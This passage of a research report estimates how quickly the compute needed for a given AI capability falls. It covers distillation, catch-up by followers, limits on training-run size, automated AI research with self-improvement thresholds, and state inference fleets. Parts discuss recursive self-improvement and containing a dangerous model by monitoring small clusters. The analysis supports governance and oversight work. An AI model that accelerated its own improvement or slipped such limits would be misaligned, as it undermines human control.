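In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes largely accepts the result. He thinks the older estimate, that the compute needed halves every eight months, is mostly an artefact of its method. He estimates that the core learning methods, apart from the Transformer, have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes much of the other improvement to better data, and some to tuning software for particular chips. The gains from tuning are limited because software can't use more than a chip's full capacity.

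Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks that scale and data both matter, but is more cautious about the experiments. The LSTM runs all used less than 1e17 FLOP, so the projections to 1e23 FLOP that he examined extend about a million times beyond them. He also points out that models improved considerably in the year before his February 2026 essay, although training compute grew little. Better data can explain that more easily than scale-dependent methods can. However, he is not sure that data explains everything, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

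*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, relies most heavily on scale. It estimates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with training runs growing as they actually did, but would have risen only 155-fold if runs had stayed at 1e18 FLOP. At that fixed size, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every seven. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the one-time switch to the Transformer, and progress would be even slower without it. Gundlach spreads the same 155-fold gain over 2012 to 2023 and gets 1.58× a year, whereas doubling every 13 months is about 1.9× a year.

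Forethought also argues that Gundlach and colleagues understated the role of scale. They counted "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each word, as a fixed twofold saving. One other study estimated a 7-fold saving at 1e22 FLOP and another a 20-fold saving at 1e20 FLOP, and in both the saving grew with the size of the training run. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, probably depends on scale too, because a weak model has few successes to learn from, but says the evidence is only suggestive.

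An experiment on public data supports Ho and Byrnes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text. They trained models on combinations of the recipes and collections and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 1e19 FLOP, better data alone cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes alone cut it 3.7-fold. Together they improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold over six years, so these gains overlapped too.

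A small project could copy all of these improvements, and some may help it more than they help a leader. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering of text helps small models most, because a large model has room to learn from poor text too. Gundlach found slightly larger gains at the smaller of the sizes in the NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest to train a very small model. The contest records also imply a 6.8-fold gain between 2019 and 2023, compared with the 2.85-fold gain predicted from the experiments with LSTMs and Transformers. Some of the contest's tricks probably work at only one size, but Gundlach also thinks the earlier experiments likely missed some real innovations.

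In small runs of fixed size, the compute needed has fallen by a factor of about 1.6 to 2.2 a year, well below 10×, a reasonable central figure for catch-up progress. Part of the difference comes from post-training, which the small experiments leave out, and another part from what followers take from the leaders.

### What followers take from the leaders

Some developers publish their models' weights. A follower that downloads one of these open-weight models does not have to repeat the original training, and can use its own compute to train the model further. In the essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel cites an Epoch AI finding that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. He argues that followers keep up so easily because data drives progress. Anyone who can query a model can train on its answers, whereas its developer's training techniques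 stay private.

The spread of methods could also explain the short delay. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and from limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers built their own within months, sometimes with several times less compute. Methods also spread when researchers talk to each other or change employers.

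Epoch AI considered developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute, and thinks distillation is probably their greatest advantage over the leaders. One test used smaller Qwen models trained on the outputs of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Distillation cut the pre-training compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and by a factor of a hundred or more on the mathematics benchmark MATH. Epoch AI doubts that savings this large extend to a model's general abilities, and guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

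Distillation into much smaller models works less well. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, while distilled models with 32 billion and 1.5 billion weights scored 62.1% and 33.8% respectively. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in general use, especially where a task needs a lot of factual knowledge. A follower that wants strong reasoning on many kinds of task would probably still have to do large-scale reinforcement learning itself.

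Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested when distillation saves compute overall, using models of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. They compared students that learned from a teacher model with models of the same size that learned from ordinary text. The students needed less compute to reach a given loss if the teacher already existed or would have other uses, and then only up to an amount of training that depended on the student's size. A developer that would have to train a teacher to produce a single student does better to train the student directly.

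An isolated project therefore gains nothing from distillation when it trains its first strong model, although it could later use that model to make cheaper ones. Student models sometimes outperformed their teachers in experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, but distillation isn't a general way for a developer to surpass its best model. Ho notes for Epoch AI that a developer that has never trained with more than 1e25 FLOP can use distillation to reproduce its best model's ability with less compute, but not to reach higher abilities with the same 1e25 FLOP.

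### A project cut off from the field

A secret project can still learn from outside work, because its staff can read published papers and use open-weight models like anyone else. It becomes isolated when leading developers stop publishing, or when they keep their best models for themselves or for selected customers. Even then, it keeps the papers, datasets and weights it already has, and loses only later improvements.

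How much a small or isolated project would lose depends partly on what companies release, and their policies change. Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but the company later moved towards closed ones. By April 2026 it reportedly planned to "eventually" offer open versions of its next generation of models, according to Epoch AI. The Chinese company Baidu moved from closed models towards open ones after DeepSeek released R1 with open weights.

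The project would also have to find new methods itself, which takes researchers and compute for experiments. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI could copy much from others, but each still spent more compute on experiments than on final training runs. A small project would have particular trouble discovering scale-dependent improvements. Gundlach and colleagues point out that these can look modest in small runs, so a developer may not recognise one until it has committed a lot of compute. A small project can adopt such a method if a larger developer has already tested and published it, so being cut off is worse for a small project than for a large one.

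### If an agreement froze the visible frontier

An agreement that stopped visible training runs from growing would remove some sources of catch-up progress. Nobody would openly release a stronger model to distil, and scale-dependent methods would stop bringing larger savings. Researchers would also have fewer chances to discover methods that work only in runs above the limit. Forethought therefore expects a limit on the size of training runs to work better than estimates based on a threefold yearly fall in required compute imply.

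Followers would still keep catching up, however. They could learn from existing models, and would probably need much less compute to match them for the first year or two. If the limit were near today's largest runs, researchers could also test new methods in runs millions of times larger than the experiments behind the low rates. They could keep improving training data and post-training, too. Ho describes recent improvement with little growth in training compute, which suggests that better data and post-training can achieve a lot on their own.

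The compute needed to match a frozen frontier would most likely fall quickly at first, as followers take what they can from the frozen leaders, and then more slowly. The slower rate might be close to the 1.6–2.2× a year from small runs, or higher if post-training keeps improving. This is a judgement from indirect evidence, since AI has had no such freeze, and it does not apply to going beyond the frozen frontier.

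### What a small or isolated project could count on

A small project with ordinary access to the field could count on most of the savings from published methods and data, and on a further several-fold saving if it could distil from a stronger model. An isolated project could count only on what it had collected before it was cut off and what it discovered itself.

The rough calculation below applies this to a capability that took a leader 5e26 FLOP. It estimates the size of the run a follower would need to match that capability two years later, assuming the follower starts with methods as good as the leader's.

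| Follower's position | Assumed reduction in compute | FLOP needed after two years | H100-equivalents for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access while the frontier advances | 10× a year | 5e24 | 1,450 |
| Frontier frozen, distillation possible | 2× a year, and 5× once | 2.5e25 | 7,200 |
| Frontier frozen, published methods only | 2× a year | 1.3e26 | 36,000 |
| Cut off from all new outside work | 1.3× a year | 3e26 | 86,000 |

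The fivefold gain is one reading of Epoch AI's "several-fold", and the calculation multiplies it in full by the gain from better methods, although such gains often overlap. The last row uses the 30% a year that Byrnes estimates for core learning methods. That rate took the work of the whole field, so it may be too high for a single project, although the project's own work on data and post-training could add to it.

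The order of the rows is much more certain than the numbers, because a follower can't distil from a model it can't query or adopt a method it doesn't know about. The numbers are based on very small training runs and a few examples of distillation. Post-training adds the most uncertainty, because its recent gains have been large and nobody has measured how they change with the size of the run. If reinforcement learning works poorly below a certain size, as Forethought suspects, a small project could copy every published method and still fail to match a leader's reasoning ability.

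## Will efficiency keep improving at this rate?

All the estimates of past progress come from years in which developers rapidly expanded their research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2025, and that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Despite this growth, efficiency improved at a fairly steady rate, which suggests that each gain took more effort than the last. Progress could slow if developers cannot keep expanding their research, or speed up if AI systems take it over.

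### Diminishing returns

Researchers can make each improvement only once. Tadepalli gives two examples of improvements that developers have already made: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training text. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed more and more researchers to keep progress steady.

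The trend may rely heavily on growing research effort. For a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year. Efficiency then doubles each time cumulative research doubles. If yearly effort stopped growing, cumulative research would take longer and longer to double. The compute needed for a fixed capability would fall 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. Over the three years it would fall 4.3-fold, compared with 27-fold if effort and efficiency kept tripling. Effort might level off because money or electricity ran short, or because states agreed to limit it.

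In July 2026, METR measured the cost of further gains using the NanoGPT speedrun contest. Two prolific contestants recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together cut training time by 9.8%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record, which came to about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The earliest records cost only about $200 per 1%, because contestants were mostly using techniques that others had invented. The cost rose once they had to invent their own, then stayed roughly level while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5.

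This is some evidence that returns do not always diminish quickly, although METR doubts that the cost would stay level over a wider range. The hours are probably too low, since one contestant spent about 500 more thinking about and discussing ideas. At $2,500 per 1%, cutting the training time to a third would take about 110 such improvements and cost $275,000, which is very little for a state. However, the contest rewards speed on fixed hardware, so some of the gains come from using the chips better and do not reduce the FLOP needed. Many of the tricks also may not work on large models.

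### The compute that research needs

Researchers need compute to test new methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much was used to test 36 pre-training innovations behind two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the FLOP used in the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware.

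Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. All the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4e19 FLOP, which one H100 could now do in just over a day. A quarter of the innovations used negligible compute, usually because they produced the same mathematical result more efficiently and could be checked without a full training run. Some of these still required many chips. For example, ZeRO, a technique for spreading training across chips, was tested on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

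Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could have developed under a limit on compute. A limit of either the total FLOP used to train GPT-2 or eight H100s would have stopped about half of them. Eight H100s draw about 11 kW with servers and cooling, so a ban on efficiency research would be much harder to verify than a limit on large training runs.

These figures probably understate the compute that research needs. They cover only experiments in published papers, leaving out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments. Barnett's sample also excludes post-training and the private methods of closed companies. But researchers under a limit would have reason to run smaller experiments and abandon poor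 ideas sooner, so a limit might have stopped fewer than half of the innovations.

Research is also becoming more compute-intensive. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the FLOP used grew 2.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar improved 1.3-fold a year. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 1e24 FLOP, or a month on 1,000 H100s. Limits that had little effect on past research could then slow new research considerably.

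It is unclear whether more researchers could make up for a shortage of compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two models to data on AI companies. In the first, labour and compute are good substitutes, so extra researchers could keep progress going. The second assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, and in it extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra compute. The data are too limited to settle which is right. One NanoGPT contestant told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", but he was working on a model that trains in a few minutes.

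### How automated research could speed itself up

AI itself is the largest potential source of extra researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed. Suppose these systems find improvements that let twice as many copies run on the same chips. Twice as many automated researchers then look for the next doubling, which is harder to find. If it takes less than twice as much work as the last one, it arrives sooner and progress accelerates, but if it takes more, progress slows.

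Forethought illustrates this with AI researchers who each write one paper a month, starting with a single researcher.

| Work needed for each doubling | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples each time | 2 papers, 2 months | 6 papers, 3 months | 18 papers, 4.5 months |
| Grows by half each time | 2 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

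The usual measure is r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software counts as doubling when the same chips produce twice as much useful AI work, either because the systems need less compute to run or because they are more capable. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one, so progress accelerates when r is above 1.

Forethought initially estimated r at about 1 to 4, based on past progress in image recognition and other fields. It lowered the estimate to about 0.5 to 2 because researchers in those fields had growing amounts of compute, which the scenario rules out. Within that range, progress could either speed up or slow down. Training time could also slow progress, since a large run can take three months or more. Forethought argues that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run.

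Even if progress eventually faded, it could be very fast at first. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, five doublings would take about 300 days and improve software roughly 30-fold. With an r of 3, the same improvement would take about 73 days. The first doubling might take longer than a month, which would lengthen both periods.

### The evidence from 2026

AI systems already do a lot of the work at the leading companies. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, so they are weak evidence about the exact share. The share also doesn't measure how much faster research became. If the 26% had previously taken 26% of the time and the rest took as long as before, research would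 be at most 1.35 times as fast.

METR's NanoGPT study tested whether AI agents could find improvements on their own. Six models each started from the contest record of March 2026, with 32 H100s and a budget of up to $10,000. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did best, cutting training time by about 1.5%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 1%. Two older models achieved no gain that held up when METR repeated the measurements. The contest's maintainer judged that only 50–60% of the two best models' gains came from changes worth adopting.

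By METR's estimate, $10,000 of human work would buy an improvement of about 4%. The agents were better value only on budgets up to about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These limits depend heavily on the assumed human cost of a 1% improvement. Raising it from $1,000 to $10,000 raises the limit for Opus 4.8 from $120 to $14,400. METR thinks its agents ran experiments inefficiently, and it did not test people and agents working together. Newer models may also do better, although Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

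Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI was already improving research enough for progress to sustain itself. They measured capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and multiplied three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per point × points gained from better efficiency

Progress accelerates if the product of the three quantities is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues put the first at 1, because efficiency and effort were both tripling each year, and the third at 6.5. For progress to accelerate, each extra point of capability would therefore have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported that its Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points, a fourfold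 gain is about 9% per point. That is below the 15% threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the reported gain is probably too high.

Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion depends on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency improved 10× a year instead of 3×, with the other inputs unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the reported gain would meet it. However, research effort may have grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. They expect the benefit of each further point to increase, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

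Tadepalli, writing in October 2026, reaches a similarly uncertain result by separating two conditions. AI must become able to do more research tasks, and it must also produce more research from the same compute, because otherwise a fixed stock of chips would have to cover more and more tasks. Each condition has its own version of r, which must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates r at 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45–2.52). Progress accelerates in 49% of his simulations overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency rates, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

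The 49% figure is the probability that recent trends are strong enough to sustain an acceleration, not the probability that one will happen within a particular period. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. The forecast also depends on the disputed rate of past efficiency gains. An acceleration is more likely if those gains were nearer 10× than 3× a year.

Chan and colleagues, who include senior researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, agree that automation had not yet reached the threshold. They cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 across three areas of AI research. If those values held after full automation and no other bottleneck slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. That is a lot to assume, because little is known about how much compute experiments will need.

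### What a stall or a jump would do to the footprint

The forecasts differ greatly after only two years. The table starts from the earlier example of a capability that takes 5e26 FLOP, or 145 MW for 100 days, and ignores improvements in chips.

| Case | First-year reduction | Second-year reduction | Power for a 100-day run after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort stops growing | 2.1× | 1.5× | 45 MW |
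| Steady progress at 3× a year | 3× | 3× | 16 MW |
| Automated research begins after one year | 3× | 30× | 1.6 MW |

The last row uses Forethought's case in which progress gradually fades, and assumes that training efficiency improves as much as software overall. This may overstate the efficiency gain, because some software improvements make a model more useful without reducing the compute needed to train it. But steady progress at 10× a year, the central estimate for matching a known capability, would reduce the power to about 1.5 MW without any jump. Uncertainty about the current rate therefore matters as much here as uncertainty about automation.

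If progress stalled, a limit on the size of training runs would stay useful for longer, and projects that were easy to find would remain so for several more years. Steady progress would let governments plan regular reductions in the limit. After a jump in efficiency, a limit could become outdated between annual reviews. Outside observers might have no warning, because the chips and buildings would look the same. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly argues that research can begin to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how much of their research AI performs and how fast their efficiency is improving. Governments would learn more from these reports than from the size of a site.

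A jump in efficiency would most likely start at a large project. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at about today's running costs, one frontier developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. A project with a hundredth of the chips could run about a hundredth as many. Small projects would benefit later, if the new methods leaked or the developer published them.

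Some of those methods might save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones, as the Transformer does. Cunningham and colleagues point out that automated research would then bring smaller gains until training compute also grew. They suggest that researchers may have found such methods because their training runs kept growing. AI systems looking for savings on a fixed number of chips might find more methods that suit small projects.

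The most reasonable forecast for the next year or two is that efficiency will keep improving at roughly the recent rate, because research effort is still growing and AI is adding to it. Beyond that, the range of forecasts should widen much more towards faster progress than towards a complete stop. The compute needed for a given capability would keep falling even if research effort stopped growing, and successfully automating research could bring several years of efficiency gains in one.

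## Does cheaper inference shrink what a state must run?

A state trains a model once, but it runs inference every time it uses the model. A few chips can run one copy of a leading model, but a million AI tasks running at once might need several hundred thousand. More efficient inference reduces the number of chips needed for a fixed amount of work, but longer reasoning and more ambitious uses push the total back up.

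### From one copy to a fleet

Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Writing one token takes about 2 FLOP for every weight the model uses, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token because it also includes calculating how to adjust the weights. Training on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes as much computation as writing 45 trillion, which would take about 14,000 years at 100 tokens a second. Developers need tens of thousands of chips only because they want to finish training within months.

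The minimum number of chips needed to run a model depends mainly on memory, since the model's weights have to fit on them. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about 1,000 gigabytes (GB). An H100 holds 80 GB, so one copy fills about 13 of them. A site with 10,000 H100s, which would draw about 14 MW with servers and cooling, could hold roughly 770 copies.

In practice the site would hold fewer copies, because a model also needs working memory for each text it is processing. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so a more realistic minimum for each copy is two servers, or 16 chips. Together these have 1,280 GB of memory, which leaves 280 GB for working memory. The site could then hold 625 copies.

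However, each copy can work on many tasks at once, because the chips can apply the same weights to several texts in one pass. If we assume for illustration that a long task needs 10 GB of working memory, each copy could handle 28 tasks at once and the whole site 17,500. The number of copies is therefore a poor guide to how much work a site can do.

A state that trains its own model already has the chips for a large fleet. The 145,000 H100-equivalents in the earlier training example could hold about 9,000 copies if they were all H100s. A state that steals the weights or downloads an open model can start with 16 chips. Barnett adds that weights are easy to copy, and that a state has no known way to prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy.

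### How fast prices are falling

The estimates that show the fastest fall in inference costs use the price that companies charge per token. Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of matching earlier models' scores fell on six benchmarks. The yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, and was 40-fold for GPT-4's performance on a set of PhD-level science questions. But a reasoning model may have a low price per token and use a great many tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes this weakness and says that training for the benchmarks probably distorted the figures. It estimates that the cost of a fixed capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

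*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest available price. It focuses on models that were the cheapest for their score when they were released. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA, which consists of hard science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on AIME, which consists of competition mathematics problems. On GPQA, the cost fell 31-fold a year for high scores and 1.7-fold for low ones.

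Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI extended a similar analysis into 2026. They found that the cost of reaching a given score had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023 across five benchmarks, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question to reach a high score on GPQA, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did so for $0.0004. Costs fell by 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year) just after a model first reached a score, but by 32% a quarter (about 5-fold a year) two years later. A state running an older capability should therefore expect much smaller savings than the o3 example suggests.

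Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a far slower fall. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with a scale of model capability to estimate the average price per token at a fixed capability. This price fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10–59%), or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026, but did not fall in the last seven months of that period. The other studies' estimates differ partly because Zhu covered the whole market, while a state could choose the most efficient model. But even the lowest prices among Zhu's more capable models fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year.

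Zhu also tried to estimate the price per completed task, which is closer to what a state needs to know. The data did not show whether that price had risen or fallen, and Zhu withdrew the result from an earlier version of the paper. The token counts were measured only once, in summer 2026, so they could not show whether a model's token use had changed. They also covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Emberson and Roodman's estimate, too few to test the 13-fold figure.

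### Why prices are a weak guide to chips

A price includes the seller's profit, which competition can reduce without reducing the number of chips needed. Emberson and Roodman suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until others match it. The cost of producing AI work may therefore be falling more slowly than its price, as Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out. Companies may also sell below cost to win customers, so Zhu warns that list prices may be far from costs.

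Prices and computation can diverge, as an example from Epoch AI shows. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to answer 27% of the problems correctly on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Token use fell almost ninefold, but the cost fell only threefold, so each token cost nearly three times as much. If GPT-5.2 is a larger model, more computation per token offset much of the saving in tokens. If OpenAI instead raised its profit margin, chip use fell by more than the cost did.

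Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove these effects by looking at open-weight models. Anyone can run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the chips. The cost of a given score fell about 4.6-fold a year on GPQA and 4.7-fold on AIME. Without the part due to cheaper hardware, it fell 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold a year.

| Estimate | Measure | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
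| Epoch AI, older series | Price per token at a fixed score | 9–900× |
| Emberson and Roodman | Lowest cost per question at a fixed score, since 2023 | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all models | Cost of a fixed benchmark score, 2024–2025 | 5.3× and 11.7× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms alone | Same, for open models after removing hardware gains | 3.2× and 3.3× |
| Zhu | Average list price per token at fixed capability, 2025–2026 | 1.7× |

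A decline of about 3× a year is the best available guide to how quickly a state could cut the H100-equivalents it needs for the same work, but the evidence is thin. The 90% intervals run from about 1.4× to 8×. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, rather than only the cheapest for their score, the gain on GPQA disappeared and the gain on AIME fell to 1.9×. Tadepalli uses the GPQA figure but objects that it rests on few open models over a short period. If chips also do 1.26 times as much work per watt each year, as in the earlier power estimates, the power needed for a fixed amount of inference falls about fourfold a year.

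### Smaller models and better use of chips

Engineers can shrink a model so that it fits on fewer chips, or they can get more work out of the chips that hold it. Both help a state that runs many copies of the model, but a state that wants only one copy benefits mainly from shrinking it.

Lower precision shrinks a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. A trillion weights take up 2 TB at 16 bits each, 1 TB at 8 bits and 0.5 TB at 4 bits, so holding them in memory requires 25, 13 and 7 H100s respectively. Smaller weights also take less time and energy to move between memory and processor. Rounding the weights can reduce accuracy somewhat, and the savings are limited because a weight can't take up less than one bit, as Steven Byrnes notes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

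Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason for the threefold yearly fall. As the largest models improve, the small models distilled from them also improve and reach scores that used to require a large model. A distilled model with a tenth of the original's weights needs about a tenth of the memory, and about a tenth of the computation per token if both models use all their weights for each token. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best open models that fit on one consumer GPU are a year or less behind the frontier on several measures.

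This comparison may overstate the value of distilled models to a state, because they tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use. Epoch AI also suspects that models below some size cannot be strong general agents regardless of training, which would be a particular problem in long, unfamiliar strategic tasks.

Sparse (mixture-of-experts) models reduce computation but not memory. Using only part of the model for each token saves energy, but the next token may need a different part, so the operator has to keep all the weights loaded. Byrnes estimates a two- to threefold gain. In data collected by Gundlach and colleagues, most of the best-value open models at higher scores were sparse, although they were often newer and may have benefited from other improvements. Dividing work between the parts adds overheads that make sparse models less efficient at small scale, so a site with a handful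 of chips may gain less than a large one.

Better serving software gets more work from each chip. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, so the chips read the large model's weights less often. Other methods compress the working memory each task uses. If each task in the earlier example needed 5 GB instead of 10, the same 16 chips would have room for 56 tasks, though each might run more slowly.

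Developers can also train models to reason more briefly. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning much shorter than Claude Sonnet 3.7's. Shorter reasoning saves time and energy on every task, but it does not reduce the number of chips needed to hold the model's weights.

### Longer reasoning and harder tasks

These savings apply to work of fixed difficulty, and users keep giving models harder work. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as matching older scores became cheaper. About half of the measured progress on GPQA accompanied higher spending on inference. The share was much smaller on AIME and on a benchmark of software bugs.

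AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, can be especially expensive to run. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of agents on long computing tasks, the average attempt required 262 calls to the model, took 94 minutes and cost about $48. The total cost per task solved ranged from $19 for the Chinese model Hunyuan hy4 to $838 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested. Between 83% and 99% of each model's budget went to tasks it never solved. A state usually can't tell beforehand which problems its model will solve, so it would need enough chips for the failures as well.

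Reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference during training because the model has to generate many attempts at each task, so more efficient inference also reduces the compute needed for this part of training. But the resulting models may need a lot of compute to run. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose argument Epoch AI examined, thinks that most of the gains come from models learning to make good use of longer reasoning. He compared scaling inference with scaling reinforcement learning, using charts that OpenAI published for o1. A hundred times more inference raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. He estimated that reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more compute for the same improvement.

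Epoch AI agrees that the gains come largely with longer reasoning, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, and training methods have probably improved since. Epoch AI also argues that high running costs are temporary. If costs fell tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later. The argument is good for known tasks, but a state that always wants to use the most capable model would keep paying the initial cost.

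Longer tasks also produce more valuable work. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research attributes the rising cost per task to longer tasks. On tasks so long that leading models complete only half of them, the models cost about 3% as much as human workers, and this share has not risen as the models have improved. The cost of replacing an hour of human work with AI may therefore be fairly stable at the frontier, even though a single task now takes far more computation.

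Total computing capacity is also growing. Epoch AI (2026) found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Companies are using cheaper inference to do more work, and a state in a strategic contest would have a similar incentive.

### Which strategic uses need a large fleet?

A state needs few copies of a model when one good answer is enough. This might be true of finding a flaw in a rival's software or solving a single problem in weapon design, because people can reuse the result without running the model again. Extra copies can explore other approaches, but they can't shorten a chain of reasoning in which every step depends on the one before. As in training, a state can use fewer chips if it can wait longer for the result.

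Other uses depend on volume. A state would need a large fleet of chips to monitor the communications of a whole population, attack thousands of computer networks at once or automate much of its office work. Large research programmes would also need one, because they have to test many ideas in parallel.

The table shows the estimated fleet for different numbers of simultaneous tasks, assuming, as before, 16 H100s and 28 tasks per copy. Power use is set at 1.4 kW per chip, including servers and cooling. The last column shows the result if inference becomes three times as efficient each year, without counting improvements in chips.

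| Tasks at once | H100s now | Power now | H100s and power after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 28 | 16 | 22 kW | 2–16 chips, 3–22 kW |
| 10,000 | 5,700 | 8 MW | 640 chips, 0.9 MW |
| 1 million | 570,000 | 800 MW | 63,000 chips, 89 MW |

The size of the smallest fleet is given as a range because a smaller model would fit on fewer chips, but the same model served faster would not. The estimates for the larger fleets depend directly on the assumed working memory, so they could easily be several times too high or too low.

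When a state needs only a few copies of a model, reducing the compute needed for inference barely changes the state's exposure, because 16 chips are already a tiny target. Such a project is exposed mainly during training, so rivals that wait until the model is finished have probably waited too long. For the same reason, Barnett argues that governments could restrain training far more easily than inference. To contain a dangerous model after training, they would have to monitor even small clusters.

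For uses that depend on volume, cheaper inference can shrink a state's fleet if a fixed amount of work is enough. If a million simultaneous tasks would achieve the state's aim, for example, its fleet could go from 800 MW to 89 MW in two years. But if the side with more AI workers wins, neither side has reason to give up chips, because each can run nine times as many tasks on the chips it already has.

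Either kind of fleet could start automated AI research, though a larger one could run more automated researchers. Barnett warns that models able to do this research could make rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone. He also points out that if a model is dangerous only when it reasons at great length, a state may still need a large cluster to use it that way. Cheaper inference would weaken that protection by shrinking the cluster needed.

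## Does a decisive model need less compute, or does the bar rise?

The calculations so far estimate how much compute a fixed capability takes as methods improve. They are the right ones if "decisive" is absolute, meaning that a model is decisive once it can do some particular thing, such as disable a rival's nuclear command system, whatever models the rival has. In that case, the physical footprint of a decisive project shrinks every year. But "decisive" can also be relative, meaning that the model has to be better than the rival's by some margin. Better methods help the rival too, so a state that wants to stay ahead still needs more compute than anyone else.

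### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace both readings to the same cause. They link the money a developer spends on training to the performance of its model in two steps:

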